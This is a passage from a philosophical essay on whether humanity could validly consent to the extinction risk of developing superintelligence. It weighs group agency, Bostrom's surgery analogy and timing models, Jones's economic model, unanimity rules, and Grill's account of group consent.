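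Real advances would probably help the girl too, perhaps enough to make the risk worthwhile. But that would be a reason to think the bargain is good for her, not that it is good for a combined person who does not exist.

Mill is an ally for Rawls here, though he may seem an odd one because he called utility "the ultimate appeal on all ethical questions". The rule he based on utility concerns what society may do to each person, and he never suggests that a large enough gain for others can turn a danger to someone into that person's own choice.

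### Is humanity a group agent?

Companies and states are also made up of separate people, yet most people are happy to say that a company took a risk. A company can do so because it is a group agent, organised to form judgements, decide and act as one. *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations* (Schwenkenbecher 2013) summarises Christian List and Philip Pettit's conditions for group agency. The group must form some picture of the world, have goals, be rational and act on the world, and it must do all of this reliably, not by accident. A shoe company meets the conditions if it forecasts its sales, closes a factory that loses money, and would still have done both if half the board had retired the year before.

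People can act together without meeting these conditions. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, describes strangers on a beach who form a human chain to reach a drowning child. They share a goal, and each of them can see that the others share it. But Pettit thinks there may be no answer to what the group would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been on a crumbling cliff, because nothing in the way the group is organised settles it. One could only guess what plan these helpful individuals would have come up with. A lifeboat crew, by contrast, has procedures for making new plans when the situation changes.

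Humanity is less organised than the rescuers on the beach, who at least share a goal. Schwenkenbecher concludes that the world's population is not a group agent. She also thinks that people so widely scattered have little chance of acting jointly, even as loosely as the rescuers do.

One might try to give humanity the organisation it lacks by holding a vote. Suppose three voters agree that a certain AI should be built only if it is safe enough and its benefits are large.

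| | The AI is safe enough | The benefits are large | Build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Ben** | Yes | No | No |
| **Carla** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each voter is consistent, the majority contradicts itself by accepting that the AI is safe enough and that the benefits are large, and then refusing to build it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It grew out of a puzzle about courts that Pettit, in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, takes from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager. Three judges must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the police forced a confession. One judge believes only that the evidence was inadmissible, another believes only that the confession was forced, and the third believes neither. Two of the three therefore favour a retrial, although a majority rejects each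 ground for it.

A group in this position has to choose between two procedures that Pettit compares in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*. Its members can discuss the premises and then vote on the conclusion, or they can vote on the premises and let the results determine the conclusion. If Anna, Ben and Carla vote on the conclusion, they reject the AI, but the group has no coherent reason for doing so. If they vote on the premises, they build it, although two of the three are against it.

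Adding more voters doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that in a vote of the whole world, 60% of people think the AI is safe enough and 60% think the benefits are large. If the two opinions are unrelated, only 36% hold both (0.6 × 0.6), so 64% are against building. The opinions might well be related, since people who like technology may be optimistic about both. But a majority would favor building only if more than five-sixths of those who accept one premise also accepted the other.

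Humanity might still be able to act as an agent. Courts and companies face the same difficulty and handle it by adopting a rule and sticking to it. But humanity has adopted no rule, and in a case like this one the choice of rule would determine whether anyone builds the system. Until people choose one, it makes little sense to ask what humanity as a whole has decided.

### States, the United Nations and a world government

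Pettit counts states as group agents, and a state can decide to build superintelligence, but it would be deciding for its own citizens at most. If a country of 400 million people went ahead, about 95% of humanity would be foreigners with no part in the decision. If several states each decided for themselves, each state's decision would still affect the citizens of the others.

The United Nations looks more promising, since almost every state belongs to it and it has procedures for reaching decisions. But its members are governments, some of which do not consult their people. Most General Assembly resolutions are only recommendations, and the Security Council, which can bind member states, has only fifteen members. The UN could perhaps help to regulate AI, but its approval of a risky project would show only that enough governments were in favour. A person who objected would be in much the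 same position as the five sailors.

A stronger world government might meet every condition for group agency and still not give the defender what he needs. Pettit argues that a human group agent depends on its members' acquiescence, meaning that they knowingly play their parts and let others play theirs. They need not do so voluntarily. For example, a worker who joins a company only to avoid starvation is still a member. Valid consent must be voluntary, so a world government could be a group agent even if the people it ruled had never consented to anything it did.

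Pettit takes the simplest model of how such a body might work from Thomas Hobbes. The members authorise a spokesperson, whose statements settle what the group thinks rather than report what it already thinks. If a world ruler with that authority announced that humanity accepted a 5% risk of extinction, the announcement would be true of the group agent, just as a chief executive can make it true that a company accepts an offer. But a woman who refused the risk would still be in danger against her will, and calling humanity an agent does not settle what consent rules could do about people like her.

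### Duties that fall on everyone

Some philosophers think humanity can have a moral standing of its own without being organised. In *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection*, Bill Wringe argues that obligations can fall on the "global collective", meaning all the rational agents alive at a given time. If everyone has a right to enough food, for instance, someone must have the duty to see that they get it. Wringe suggests that where nobody else has that duty, it falls on everyone together.

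Wringe grants that on most accounts the world's population is not an agent. The obvious objection is that only agents can have obligations, since there is no point in telling something what it ought to do if it cannot deliberate. Wringe answers that the one who has the obligation need not be the one who receives the instruction. For example, if small children ought to keep quiet in a theatre, their parents must see to it. He also suggests that the German people in 1945 might have had a collective responsibility to hold members of the Nazi regime legally liable. No German state existed to do this, and no individual could do it alone, but individuals could help to set up a state with proper courts.

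Schwenkenbecher rejects this extension to the whole world. She argues that five passers-by at a car crash can have a joint duty to save the driver because they are able to save him together, but that all the people on Earth lack any comparable ability to act. Wringe argues in *Global obligations, collective capacities, and 'ought implies can'* (2020) that one prominent objection of this kind depends on a version of "ought implies can" that does not suit things people can only do together. Aas's *Distributing Collective Obligation* (2015) also defends obligations for unorganised groups, provided that each member has a duty to be ready to do their part and that the members' readiness makes it likely enough that the group will act.

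Even if Wringe is right, that does not help the defender of the gamble. People can have a duty before they have organised themselves to carry it out, as the Germans of 1945 perhaps did, but they cannot have made a decision before anyone has decided. If humanity has a collective duty about AI, it is most likely a duty to organise well enough to control the danger, which would hardly help someone who wanted to build AI without permission.

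Wringe (2025) argues in *What Can We Do?* that people can properly feel a kind of collective regret over a harm that no existing agent could have prevented, if they could have formed a group that would have prevented it. This may well be the right attitude for people who fail to organise against a shared danger. But they would regret not having acted together, and it would be strange to treat that regret as evidence that they had chosen the danger.

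The global collective also leaves out babies, because it includes only rational agents. Even if all its members could somehow make a single choice together, they would be choosing for babies who would die with them.

### Is anyone left on the shore?

The boat example depends on the assumption that a danger to all of humanity is a danger to nobody else. People not yet born may be an exception, though philosophers disagree about whether never existing can harm someone. Animals are a clearer exception, since billions are alive now and can suffer.

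How human extinction would affect other animals depends on its cause. If a disease killed only people, elephants would probably do rather well, while hens in locked sheds would die of thirst within days. A superintelligence that destroyed humanity by making the planet uninhabitable would kill the elephants too.

Mill thought that both morality and the law should take account of animals. In *Utilitarianism* he extended the concern for happiness to "the whole sentient creation", and in his *Principles of Political Economy* he defended laws against cruelty to animals. One could argue that his remark about mutual agreement leaves animals out, since it covers matters that regard "no persons but themselves" and animals are not persons, but he would not have accepted that starving a dog concerns only its owner.

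Animals cannot consent to the risk, so no agreement among humans could make it consensual for them. Their inability to consent is not enough reason to forbid the risk, since people endanger animals whenever they drive down a country road, and few would give up driving for that reason. But if harm to animals counts at all, a risk that threatens them is not purely humanity's own affair, even if all humans take it together.

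## Is building superintelligence like a patient choosing risky surgery?

We can compare humanity to a single patient without believing that humanity is a single self. Everyone now alive will die, usually of age or disease, and superintelligence might be able to cure both. If so, refusing a risk of extinction isn't the safe choice, because those who refuse will die anyway, only later.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with advanced heart disease. Without the operation, the patient might live for several months, with a small but growing chance each day of a fatal heart attack. The operation might kill him at once, or it might give him many more years in better health. His decision depends on how he feels about risk, how much he values distant years, and whether a better surgeon will soon be available.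 Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which critics of AI development often use and which Hunt and Yampolskiy argued in 2023 was less risky than AI development. A roulette player can avoid harm by refusing to play, but people would still age and die if they stopped developing AI.

The surgery comparison is better than Russian roulette in one respect, since it counts the deaths that will happen without AI. For Mill's question, though, both comparisons are flawed because they assume that whoever chooses the risk is the only one who bears it. The roulette player and the heart patient each risk their own life, so their choices are self-regarding from the start.

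### When the gamble lengthens life

Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, evaluating outcomes by how they affect people now alive. In his first model, he considers only whether launching superintelligence would raise their average life expectancy.

He assumes that without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly the global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He also assumes that if superintelligence succeeds, medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would then live another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

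Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching then gives people (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years, and never launching gives them 40. Launching is better if

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

At a 5% risk, people would have 1,330 expected years instead of 40. The threshold is so high because the assumed gain is so large. If success added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

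The general formula also allows for life getting better. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence and m₁ the chance after a successful launch, with q₀ and q₁ as the quality of life before and after. Someone with a constant yearly chance m of dying has 1/m years left on average, so launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀).

For example, if success added 20 years and also made every year twice as good, the threshold would rise from 33% to 67%.

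### What impatience and caution change

The simple model values a year of life in the thirty-third century as highly as next year. Many people don't, and Bostrom allows for this by discounting future years, typically by 3% a year. At that rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. This lowers the simple model's threshold from 97% to about 44%. But if life after superintelligence would be much better, discounting can also give an impatient person a reason to want it sooner.

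Bostrom also notes that few people would toss a coin to decide whether to double their remaining lifespan or die on the spot. He therefore uses a curve from health economics on which each extra year is worth less than the one before, which makes his results somewhat more conservative. Leaving discounting aside, someone with his medium setting would reject the coin toss but accept a 40% chance of immediate death for a 60% chance of doubling their remaining years. Even with his most cautious setting, they would accept about a 36% chance of death. Plenty of people would surely refuse a gamble like that, and the models barely account for them.

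### Waiting for a better surgeon

The patient can also postpone the operation. If safety research makes superintelligence less dangerous every year, waiting reduces the risk of extinction, but some people will die of other causes in the meantime. How long people should wait depends on how fast the risk falls compared with how fast those deaths accumulate.

In Bostrom's basic timing model, the risk starts at p₀ and shrinks at a continuous rate r. The best time to launch is

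t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately if that gives zero or less. In other words, people should wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and that level is about 19%. Starting from a 50% risk, people would wait a little over nine years. Starting from 20%, they would wait about eight months.

The formula gives the longest waits when the initial risk is high and safety progress is slow but still worth waiting for. If safety work removed only 1% of the remaining risk each year, launching immediately would be best at a 50% risk, because people would be dying of other causes faster than the danger was falling. An early launch is also best when progress is very fast, since the danger soon becomes small. If the initial risk is extremely high and safety hardly improves, the best choice can be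 never to launch.

Bostrom expects safety progress to be fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can test it instead of guessing what it will be like. In many of his later scenarios, the best plan is therefore "swift to harbor, slow to berth": reach the capability quickly, then pause for months or a few years before wide deployment.

He also models safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. With such tests, the best plan is to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than launch on a fixed date. But the tests usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, a difference of 820 million expected deaths with 8.2 billion people alive.

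Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, which makes any of these plans hard to carry out. A patient in this position would have to set the date of his operation without knowing whether his surgeon was improving. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines what a regulator could promise without knowing how productive safety research is. Its numerical scenario uses the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control, which need not mean extinction. In this scenario, development at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. A laboratory can reduce the risk to 8% by first putting all its computing power into safety, then following the original development path about a year late while continuing safety work. The 8% figure assumes the lowest research productivity at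 which this plan meets the regulator's limits. If research is less productive, meeting the same limit on risk could require years more delay.

### One operation for everyone

A 40% risk of death can be a good bet for an old man and a bad one for a young woman. Suppose he has eight years left without superintelligence and she has 60. Launching it would add 20 years to each of their lives if it succeeds and kill them both if it fails.

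| | The old man | The young woman |
|---|---|---|
| **Years left without a launch** | 8 | 60 |
| **Years left if it succeeds** | 28 | 80 |
| **Expected years at a 30% risk** | 19.6 | 56 |
| **Expected years at a 40% risk** | 16.8 | 48 |
| **Launching helps if the risk is below** | 71% | 25% |

At a 40% risk, he would more than double his life expectancy and she would lose 12 years of hers. In ordinary medicine, this would be no problem, because he could have the operation now and she could wait thirty years or never have it. But superintelligence would be one operation on both of them, at the same time and with the same chance of death.

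Averaging the two people's remaining years hides the conflict between them. The average is 34 years, and an imaginary patient with that long left would gain life expectancy at any risk below 37%. At a 30% risk, that patient would gain almost four years, while the young woman would lose four.

If success gave each of them much more, say 1,400 years, the two would almost agree on whether to launch, since his risk threshold would be over 99% and hers about 96%. But they would still disagree about when. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year. If their yearly chances of dying stay constant, then by Bostrom's formula he should launch now and she should wait nearly 13 years. Waiting would raise her life expectancy from 700 years to almost 1,000. It would cut his from 700 to about 250, because he would have roughly a four-in-five chance of dying before the launch.

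Bostrom acknowledges this conflict. He thinks people who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose or less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. He adds that what people say they want may not follow this pattern. They may disagree about how dangerous AI is, for instance, or an old man may want a later launch for the sake of a grandchild.

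### Who should come first?

Public policy often gives extra weight to people who are worse off. Bostrom thinks that doing so here would usually favour an earlier launch, because the sick and the poor have more to gain and are less able to wait. He argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

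It is less obvious whether an old person counts as worse off than a young one. An 80-year-old has fewer years ahead of him, but he has already lived 80. Bostrom rejects the idea that years already lived should weaken someone's claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a treatment that would let one of them live to 50. It seems implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just because he has lived less. One alternative is to compare people's total lifespans, which would give the two equal claims.

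A different view is that dying before about 70 is bad, but living beyond that age is not much better. This would favour a significantly later launch, since the young would have a great deal to lose and the old very little to gain. Bostrom suspects that people find the view attractive because old age now so often means pain, illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, which suggests that they still valued living longer.

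Concern for other people doesn't clearly favour either waiting or hurrying. Grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but grandchildren may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake, and Bostrom thinks the two roughly cancel out. If policy gives extra weight to the old, it also gives some extra weight to the younger people they love, which slightly favours waiting.

Rawls's objection still applies however a planner weighs these claims, because giving the old man's interests extra weight does not compensate the young woman for her risk.

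In practice, nobody can simply choose the date. Bostrom points out that efforts to slow AI down could themselves do harm, for example by driving the work into secret military projects, and that a temporary pause could become permanent. This could happen, for instance, if the people in charge were never very old or very sick. Each new group would have its own good reasons to wait a few more decades, and the old and sick of each generation would die waiting. The result therefore depends on who decides, even if everyone uses the same formula.

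### Jones's representative person

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, also compares AI's benefits with a risk of extinction, but he begins with higher consumption rather than medicine. In the first model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He says the risk figures are "completely made up" and uses them only to illustrate the trade-off.

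Whether the risk from AI is worth taking depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people. Jones starts from estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or about six times the average person's yearly consumption of about $40,000. As people get richer, they value another year of life more relative to further consumption. With 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction, it is best to keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, and then stop.

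If people's wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, a common assumption in economics, they should stop after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. If extra money loses its value faster (a "risk aversion" of 2 instead of 1), they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a total risk of 4%. If the risk from AI were 2% a year instead of 1%, they should never start under either assumption.

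Jones then considers a risk that people take once, at the start. This table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting in that model. In the columns with longer lives, AI also halves the yearly death rate, so life expectancy rises from 100 years to 200.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
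| **1.01** | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| **2** | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| **3** | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For a cautious person, even infinite wealth justifies hardly any risk, because money can add only so much to a life. Longer life is different, since it offers more of what extinction takes away. This supports Bostrom's decision to concentrate on medicine. It also means that much of the case for taking a large risk depends on AI delivering the cures.

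The main results apply to an average person with one assumed attitude to risk. Jones notes that real people would disagree, with the poor more willing to gamble than the rich. Suppose that AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, that risk aversion is 2, and that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. Under his equations, someone who consumes half the American average would want to use AI for about 11 years, with a total extinction risk of about 11%. Someone at the average would stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. Someone who consumes twice the average would never turn it on.

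If society follows the average person's taste for risk, the poorer person gets less growth than he wants and the richer person faces a 4% chance of death that she would have refused. Rich people may be wrong to put their comfort above other people's escape from poverty, but we cannot settle that by asking how much risk the average person would accept.

### Criticisms and replies

Readers of Bostrom's working paper objected that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Many want their children to grow up and humanity to continue. A man might accept a 30% risk of death for another 20 years of life if he were the only one who could die, but refuse the same risk if his daughter would die with him. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives, but leaves the value of future generations for separate work. He replied that he thinks the person-affecting view may be part of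 the truth about ethics, though not all of it, and that it is useful to work out separately what each part implies.

That is a fair defence of the method, but a risk that looks acceptable on this view may seem unacceptable once people count everything they care about. For example, a father's wish for his daughter to outlive him is one of his own interests, and he can count it without caring about unborn strangers.

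A more disturbing objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom writes that one could treat the probability of extinction more generally as the expected fraction of people who die at the launch. The critic then imagines a government that kills a randomly chosen 97% of humanity and gives the surviving 3% 1,400 years of life each. Everyone's life expectancy before the draw would rise from 40 years to 42, so this is an improvement under the simple model, though almost everyone would call it mass murder. And if future people matter at all, a 97% chance of extinction seems even worse than the lottery, which leaves survivors who could rebuild.

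Bostrom replied that he had never offered 97% as an acceptable risk. It is only the risk above which a launch would no longer raise life expectancy under the model's assumptions, and his later models include some factors the first omits. He also suggested that killing people by lottery might differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and that the lottery would leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives.

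The first part of the reply is correct, and it makes the 97% figure much less useful for justifying a launch. The distinction between killing and letting die might help defend a government that merely declines to ban AI, but it is less help to a developer, who would be building the thing that killed people. A woman who didn't want to gamble has little reason to be comforted that extinction would treat everyone alike.

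Jones acknowledges the same problem in his own work. In his models, the certain death of 10% of the population is equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. He notes that many people feel the two are different, and that the acceptable risk could be lower in models that reflect this.

Other critics argued that ordinary medicine might learn to slow ageing without superintelligence. A heart patient who expected an effective drug next year would probably postpone his operation. Bostrom agreed that progress against ageing would justify a longer wait, but said that it had been slow so far. His paper includes cases in which ordinary death rates fall sharply before the launch, and the best waiting times in these cases are longer, especially if people discount the future less. It does not estimate how likely such a fall is, which a patient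 would want to know before agreeing to surgery.

Critics also doubted that everyone would share in the benefits. In the models, everyone lives longer if the launch succeeds, but the treatments might reach only some people. In the version with 20 extra years, someone with 40 years left would accept a risk of up to 33%. If she had only a 50% chance of receiving the treatment, she would gain ten years on average, and the highest risk worth taking would fall to 20%. The models also include no outcome worse than death. Someone who feared that a powerful few might use AI to enslave everyone else would have a further reason to refuse, which the thresholds don't reflect.

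### A good bet and permission to place it

One objection to the surgery comparison was that a patient decides about his own operation, while Bostrom's calculations look like those of a planner who schedules one operation for everybody. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably does make the final decision, and that the analysis can inform that decision, as it can inform decisions about AI, whoever ought to make them. He also writes in the paper that the results do not by themselves support any particular policy.

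His answer is right about surgery. If a cardiologist calculates that a bypass would add six years to a man's life expectancy, the man has a good reason to have one. If he refuses, the surgeon may explain the figures again, but operating anyway would be paternalism. Doctors sometimes operate on an unconscious patient who would probably have agreed, but most of the people superintelligence would endanger are conscious and able to refuse.

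Suppose a hospital has a gas that could cure heart disease but has a 40% chance of killing everyone who breathes it. The staff can release it only through the ventilation system. A dying heart patient would have a good reason to breathe it, and his consent would be valid. But a young woman with a broken ankle is in the next ward. The doctors may be able to show that the gas would lengthen her life on average too, since she might have heart trouble in fifty years. They could try to persuade her with the figures, but if she still refused, the heart patient's consent would not entitle them to release the gas.

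## What would it take for humanity to consent?

The doctors in the hospital could at least ask the patients before releasing the gas. If every patient gave valid consent, Mill's principle would leave them free to breathe it, even at a 40% risk of death. The same would be true of superintelligence if everyone in danger agreed to the risk. For their consent to be valid, they would all have to be competent, informed, undeceived and free to refuse. In medicine, patients may also change their minds before the treatment begins.

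### Asking 8.2 billion people

If the United Nations tried to ask everyone on Earth whether they would accept a 5% risk of extinction in return for the cures, about 30% of them would be children. In 2024, 2,413 million of the world's 8,162 million people were under 18, according to *how many children under 5 worldwide* (2024), a calculation from the UN's *World Population Prospects 2024*. *Afrika'nın yaklaşık yarısı çocuk* (Duyar, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure of 2,409 million for 2025.

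No baby would understand the question, though some seventeen-year-olds would understand it as well as their parents do. Waiting for the children to grow up wouldn't help, because there would be new babies by then. Parents could answer for their children, as they do when a child needs an operation, but they are supposed to choose what is best for that child. A father with a failing heart might badly want the cures, while his healthy daughter might be better off without the gamble. If she had leukaemia, he could reasonably say yes for her. Parents who answered honestly for their children would therefore disagree, but all the children would face the same risk.

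Many adults know nothing about superintelligence, though a long and expensive public education campaign could partly fix that. Disagreement among experts about the danger is a harder problem. If half the experts put the risk at 1% and half at 19%, the average is 10%, but a voter who heard only the average would not know that no expert believed it.

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that people rarely know the probabilities of real dangers and should allow for the chance that the experts are wrong. He imagines checking a revolver, finding it empty and saying he knows it is unloaded. If someone then points it at his head and asks whether to pull the trigger, he can sensibly say no. His evidence is the same, but his life now depends on it. Likewise, a voter might accept an expert's figure of 1% in conversation and still want better evidence before staking her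 children's lives on it.

Disagreement among experts does not make consent impossible. A patient can validly agree to be the first to try a drug with unknown dangers, as long as her doctors tell her they are unknown. AI developers could be just as honest, and outsiders could check their tests. But the developers know most about the danger and have the most to gain from consent. If they hid a failed safety test, people's consent would not cover the concealed danger, just as a boxer who agrees to a fight does not agree to be hit with a weighted glove.

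Freedom is harder to secure. A secret ballot would stop people from being bullied into an answer, but they must also be able to refuse. Suppose a government has already decided to launch, whatever the result of the vote. People who vote yes may mean it, but they haven't given permission, because voting no would not have stopped the launch. A patient's yes gives the surgeon permission because her no would have stopped him. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Pak-Hang Wong raises this problem for geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the climate to counter climate change, and asks how consent could be voluntary when people cannot opt out. When a risk is shared, a refusal protects the person who refuses only if it stops the project for everyone.

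Consent to a launch can still be valid even if nobody could withdraw it after a fatal one. A parachutist cannot change his mind halfway down, but he still chose to jump. People could keep the power to withdraw until the launch, and developers could build the system in stages, with a chance to stop after each one. This would work only if everyone knew which stage was the last chance to stop. If the system became impossible to switch off before anyone noticed, people would lose the power to withdraw without having agreed to give it up.

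Good institutions could therefore greatly reduce ignorance, secrecy, intimidation and haste, but babies would still not be competent to consent, and anyone who refused the risk would still have nowhere else to live.

### "They would agree if they understood"

Hypothetical consent is the agreement that people would give under certain conditions, such as being rational and well informed. Doctors rely on it when they operate on an unconscious patient who would probably have agreed. A defender of the gamble might say that everyone would accept the risk if they understood what AI could do for them.

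If the patient wakes up and refuses, the doctors' guess about what the patient would want no longer matters. A man who would happily have lent his car to a neighbour can still complain if he was at home and the neighbour took it without asking.

Wong explains why hypothetical consent may also be redundant. It is supposed to justify a decision because the imagined conditions are fair or reasonable. But if the decision has those merits, we can appeal to them directly. For example, if a launch is justified because it would give everyone a longer life, saying that people "would agree" to it adds nothing.

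They probably would not all agree, either. Wong notes that people hold different but reasonable views of a good life, so it is hard to describe ideal conditions that all of them would accept. Hansson adds that people use different rules for deciding under risk, and that nobody has shown that they would reach a consensus. A theorist can assume that they all use the same rule, but then the agreement follows from the rule, and consent adds nothing to the argument. The old man and the young woman considering superintelligence as an operation could both know every figure, make no mistakes and still disagree.

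### A veto for everyone

A unanimity rule would respect every refusal, since the launch could not go ahead until everybody agreed. But even if only one adult in a million refused, that would be about 5,700 people, and any one of them could stop the launch.

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock ask what voting rule a sensible person would choose for a group she belongs to. She should choose the rule that minimizes the harm she expects from other people's decisions plus the time and effort of reaching agreement. As more people have to agree, the expected harm falls, reaching zero when her own consent is necessary. But the time and effort rise, and they climb steeply near unanimity.

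Some invented figures for a village of 100 people show how this works.

| People who must agree | Cost of others' decisions | Cost of reaching agreement | Total | Total if others' decisions cost 100 times more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| **51** | 30 | 10 | 40 | 3,010 |
| **67** | 18 | 15 | 33 | 1,815 |
| **90** | 5 | 50 | 55 | 550 |
| **100** | 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

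For an ordinary matter such as street lighting, a two-thirds majority burdens the villagers least of these rules. If a bad decision would do each villager 100 times as much harm, unanimity burdens them least. Buchanan and Tullock likewise think that people who might suffer severe damage would want a rule close to unanimity. Their example is a zoning board that may need the agreement of nearly all the neighbours before it changes what an owner can do with his land.

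Under the rule in the first row, any one villager can act for the whole village, just as any one of the twenty nations could spray sulphate into the atmosphere. Buchanan and Tullock consider this even worse than giving the power to one named person. A single roads commissioner would cost taxpayers less than letting anyone order repairs to his own street at public expense. If several companies can each build superintelligence without permission, humanity's present rule is close to the one in the first row.

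The last column assumes that higher stakes don't raise the cost of reaching agreement, which is doubtful for AI. Buchanan and Tullock include the value of bargains that people never make in this cost. If superintelligence could cure disease, people might die because of a failure to agree, too. Requiring unanimity would also let the most pessimistic voter decide, as a veto does on the Security Council.

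Another difficulty is that people could demand money for giving up their veto. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock argue that if a change benefits people overall and bargaining costs nothing, the winners can pay the losers enough for everyone to agree. AI developers could pay people to accept the risk. At Jones's figure of $250,000 for a year of life, an American with 40 years left might want about $500,000 to accept a 5% risk of death. Paying 340 million Americans that much would cost $170 trillion. Some people would refuse any sum, and others who would have accepted $500,000 would hold out for more, knowing that the launch could not happen without them.

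Buchanan and Tullock argue that people may accept less than a veto because they choose a voting rule before they know which votes they will lose. Someone who expects to win some votes and lose others may come out ahead under majority rule because it requires much less bargaining than unanimity, so everyone might agree to let majorities decide. That reasoning depends on a long series of votes. A villager who loses a vote on street lighting may win one on a new road next year, but if he loses the vote on extinction and the gamble goes badly, there will be no later votes for him to win. Humanity has also never agreed, unanimously or otherwise, to settle such questions by majority.

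Someone who insisted on a veto over every risk would have to give one to everyone else. Hansson notes that any resident could then stop other people from driving through her town or heating their houses with coal, resulting in "a society of stalemates". Most people accept that neighbours may expose them to small risks under fair arrangements. Requiring everyone's consent is more plausible for a danger that could kill everyone, but no real proposal could meet that requirement, so it does little to show which proposals are better.

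### When most people are willing

Liberal philosophers have often accepted less than unanimous consent. In 1980, Richard Arneson discussed men who valued their honour enough to fight a duel if challenged, but would much rather never be challenged. A law against duelling helps these men, though a few others would like to keep the option. Gerald Dworkin wrote in 1983 about fluoride in drinking water, which most people may want for their teeth and a minority may not. Both held that such a measure is not paternalistic if its purpose is to benefit the people who want it, as did Joel Feinberg in *Harm to Self* (1986).

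Grill calls this the standard view, though "willing majority view" describes it better. On this view, if most people wanted to launch superintelligence, a government could do so for their sake without being paternalistic toward the minority. The minority could still object that nobody had asked for their consent to the risk of dying.

Grill objects in *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent* (2009) that the view depends too much on the policy-maker's motive. If a minister introduced a good law to win a bet, her motive would count against her but not against the law. The view also assumes that a policy has a single purpose fixed in advance, whereas a good policy-maker should weigh the preferences of everyone the policy affects. Real laws rarely have a single purpose. In his later chapter, Grill points out that hundreds of legislators may vote for the same law for different reasons, including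 party loyalty and their own careers.

His most serious objection is that a law the majority wants still restricts the liberty of those who do not consent. Arneson and Feinberg admitted that a non-paternalistic law could be unfair, but they did not mention this restriction. If the majority's willingness were enough, a majority who liked exercise and early nights could impose them on everyone else.

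Grill therefore asks when policy-makers may treat a divided group as if it had consented. He calls this "group consent" and says the phrase is only a metaphor, because individuals do the consenting. He also distinguishes it from a democratic vote, since a legitimate parliament may have authority to pass a law that many people reject, but that is a separate justification from consent. For example, the patients on a ward could not authorise an operation on one of them by voting for it.

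### Fractions and motives

Grill starts with the simple rule that a group consents if a large enough fraction of its members do. A liberal who cares more about leaving people alone should require a larger fraction.

The rule goes wrong when people consent for someone else's good. Suppose a ban on an unhealthy habit affects two groups. People in the first group rarely indulge but support the ban because they think it will help the second group, who indulge often and oppose it. Grill thinks the supporters are simply joining a paternalistic policy-maker, and that a million of them would justify the ban no better than a thousand. So he tries counting only people who consent out of self-interest.

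He tests this on a town of 24 people that is considering a ban on gambling. Twenty are addicts who want the ban for their own sake. Two are altruists who hardly ever gamble and support it for the addicts' sake, and two love gambling and oppose it. If group consent requires 70% of all members to consent out of self-interest, the town consents, with 83%. If five more altruists arrived, it would fall short, with 69%. If four more people who love gambling arrived instead, it would still consent, with 71%. Five supporters would do more to prevent group consent than four opponents, which seems absurd.

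Grill's solution is to compare the self-interested consenters with the people who do not consent and leave the altruistic consenters out of the calculation.

| | Self-interested consenters as a share of all members | As a share with altruists left out |
|---|---|---|
| **Original town** | 20 of 24 (83%) | 20 of 22 (91%) |
| **Five altruists arrive** | 20 of 29 (69%) | 20 of 22 (91%) |
| **Four opponents arrive instead** | 20 of 28 (71%) | 20 of 26 (77%) |

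People may also refuse for someone else's sake, so Grill considers leaving altruistic refusals out as well. But then two self-interested supporters could outvote one self-interested opponent in a group with a million altruists, whose views would not count. He suggests that altruists might get part of a vote, and that the answers of people with mixed motives might be split between the two categories.

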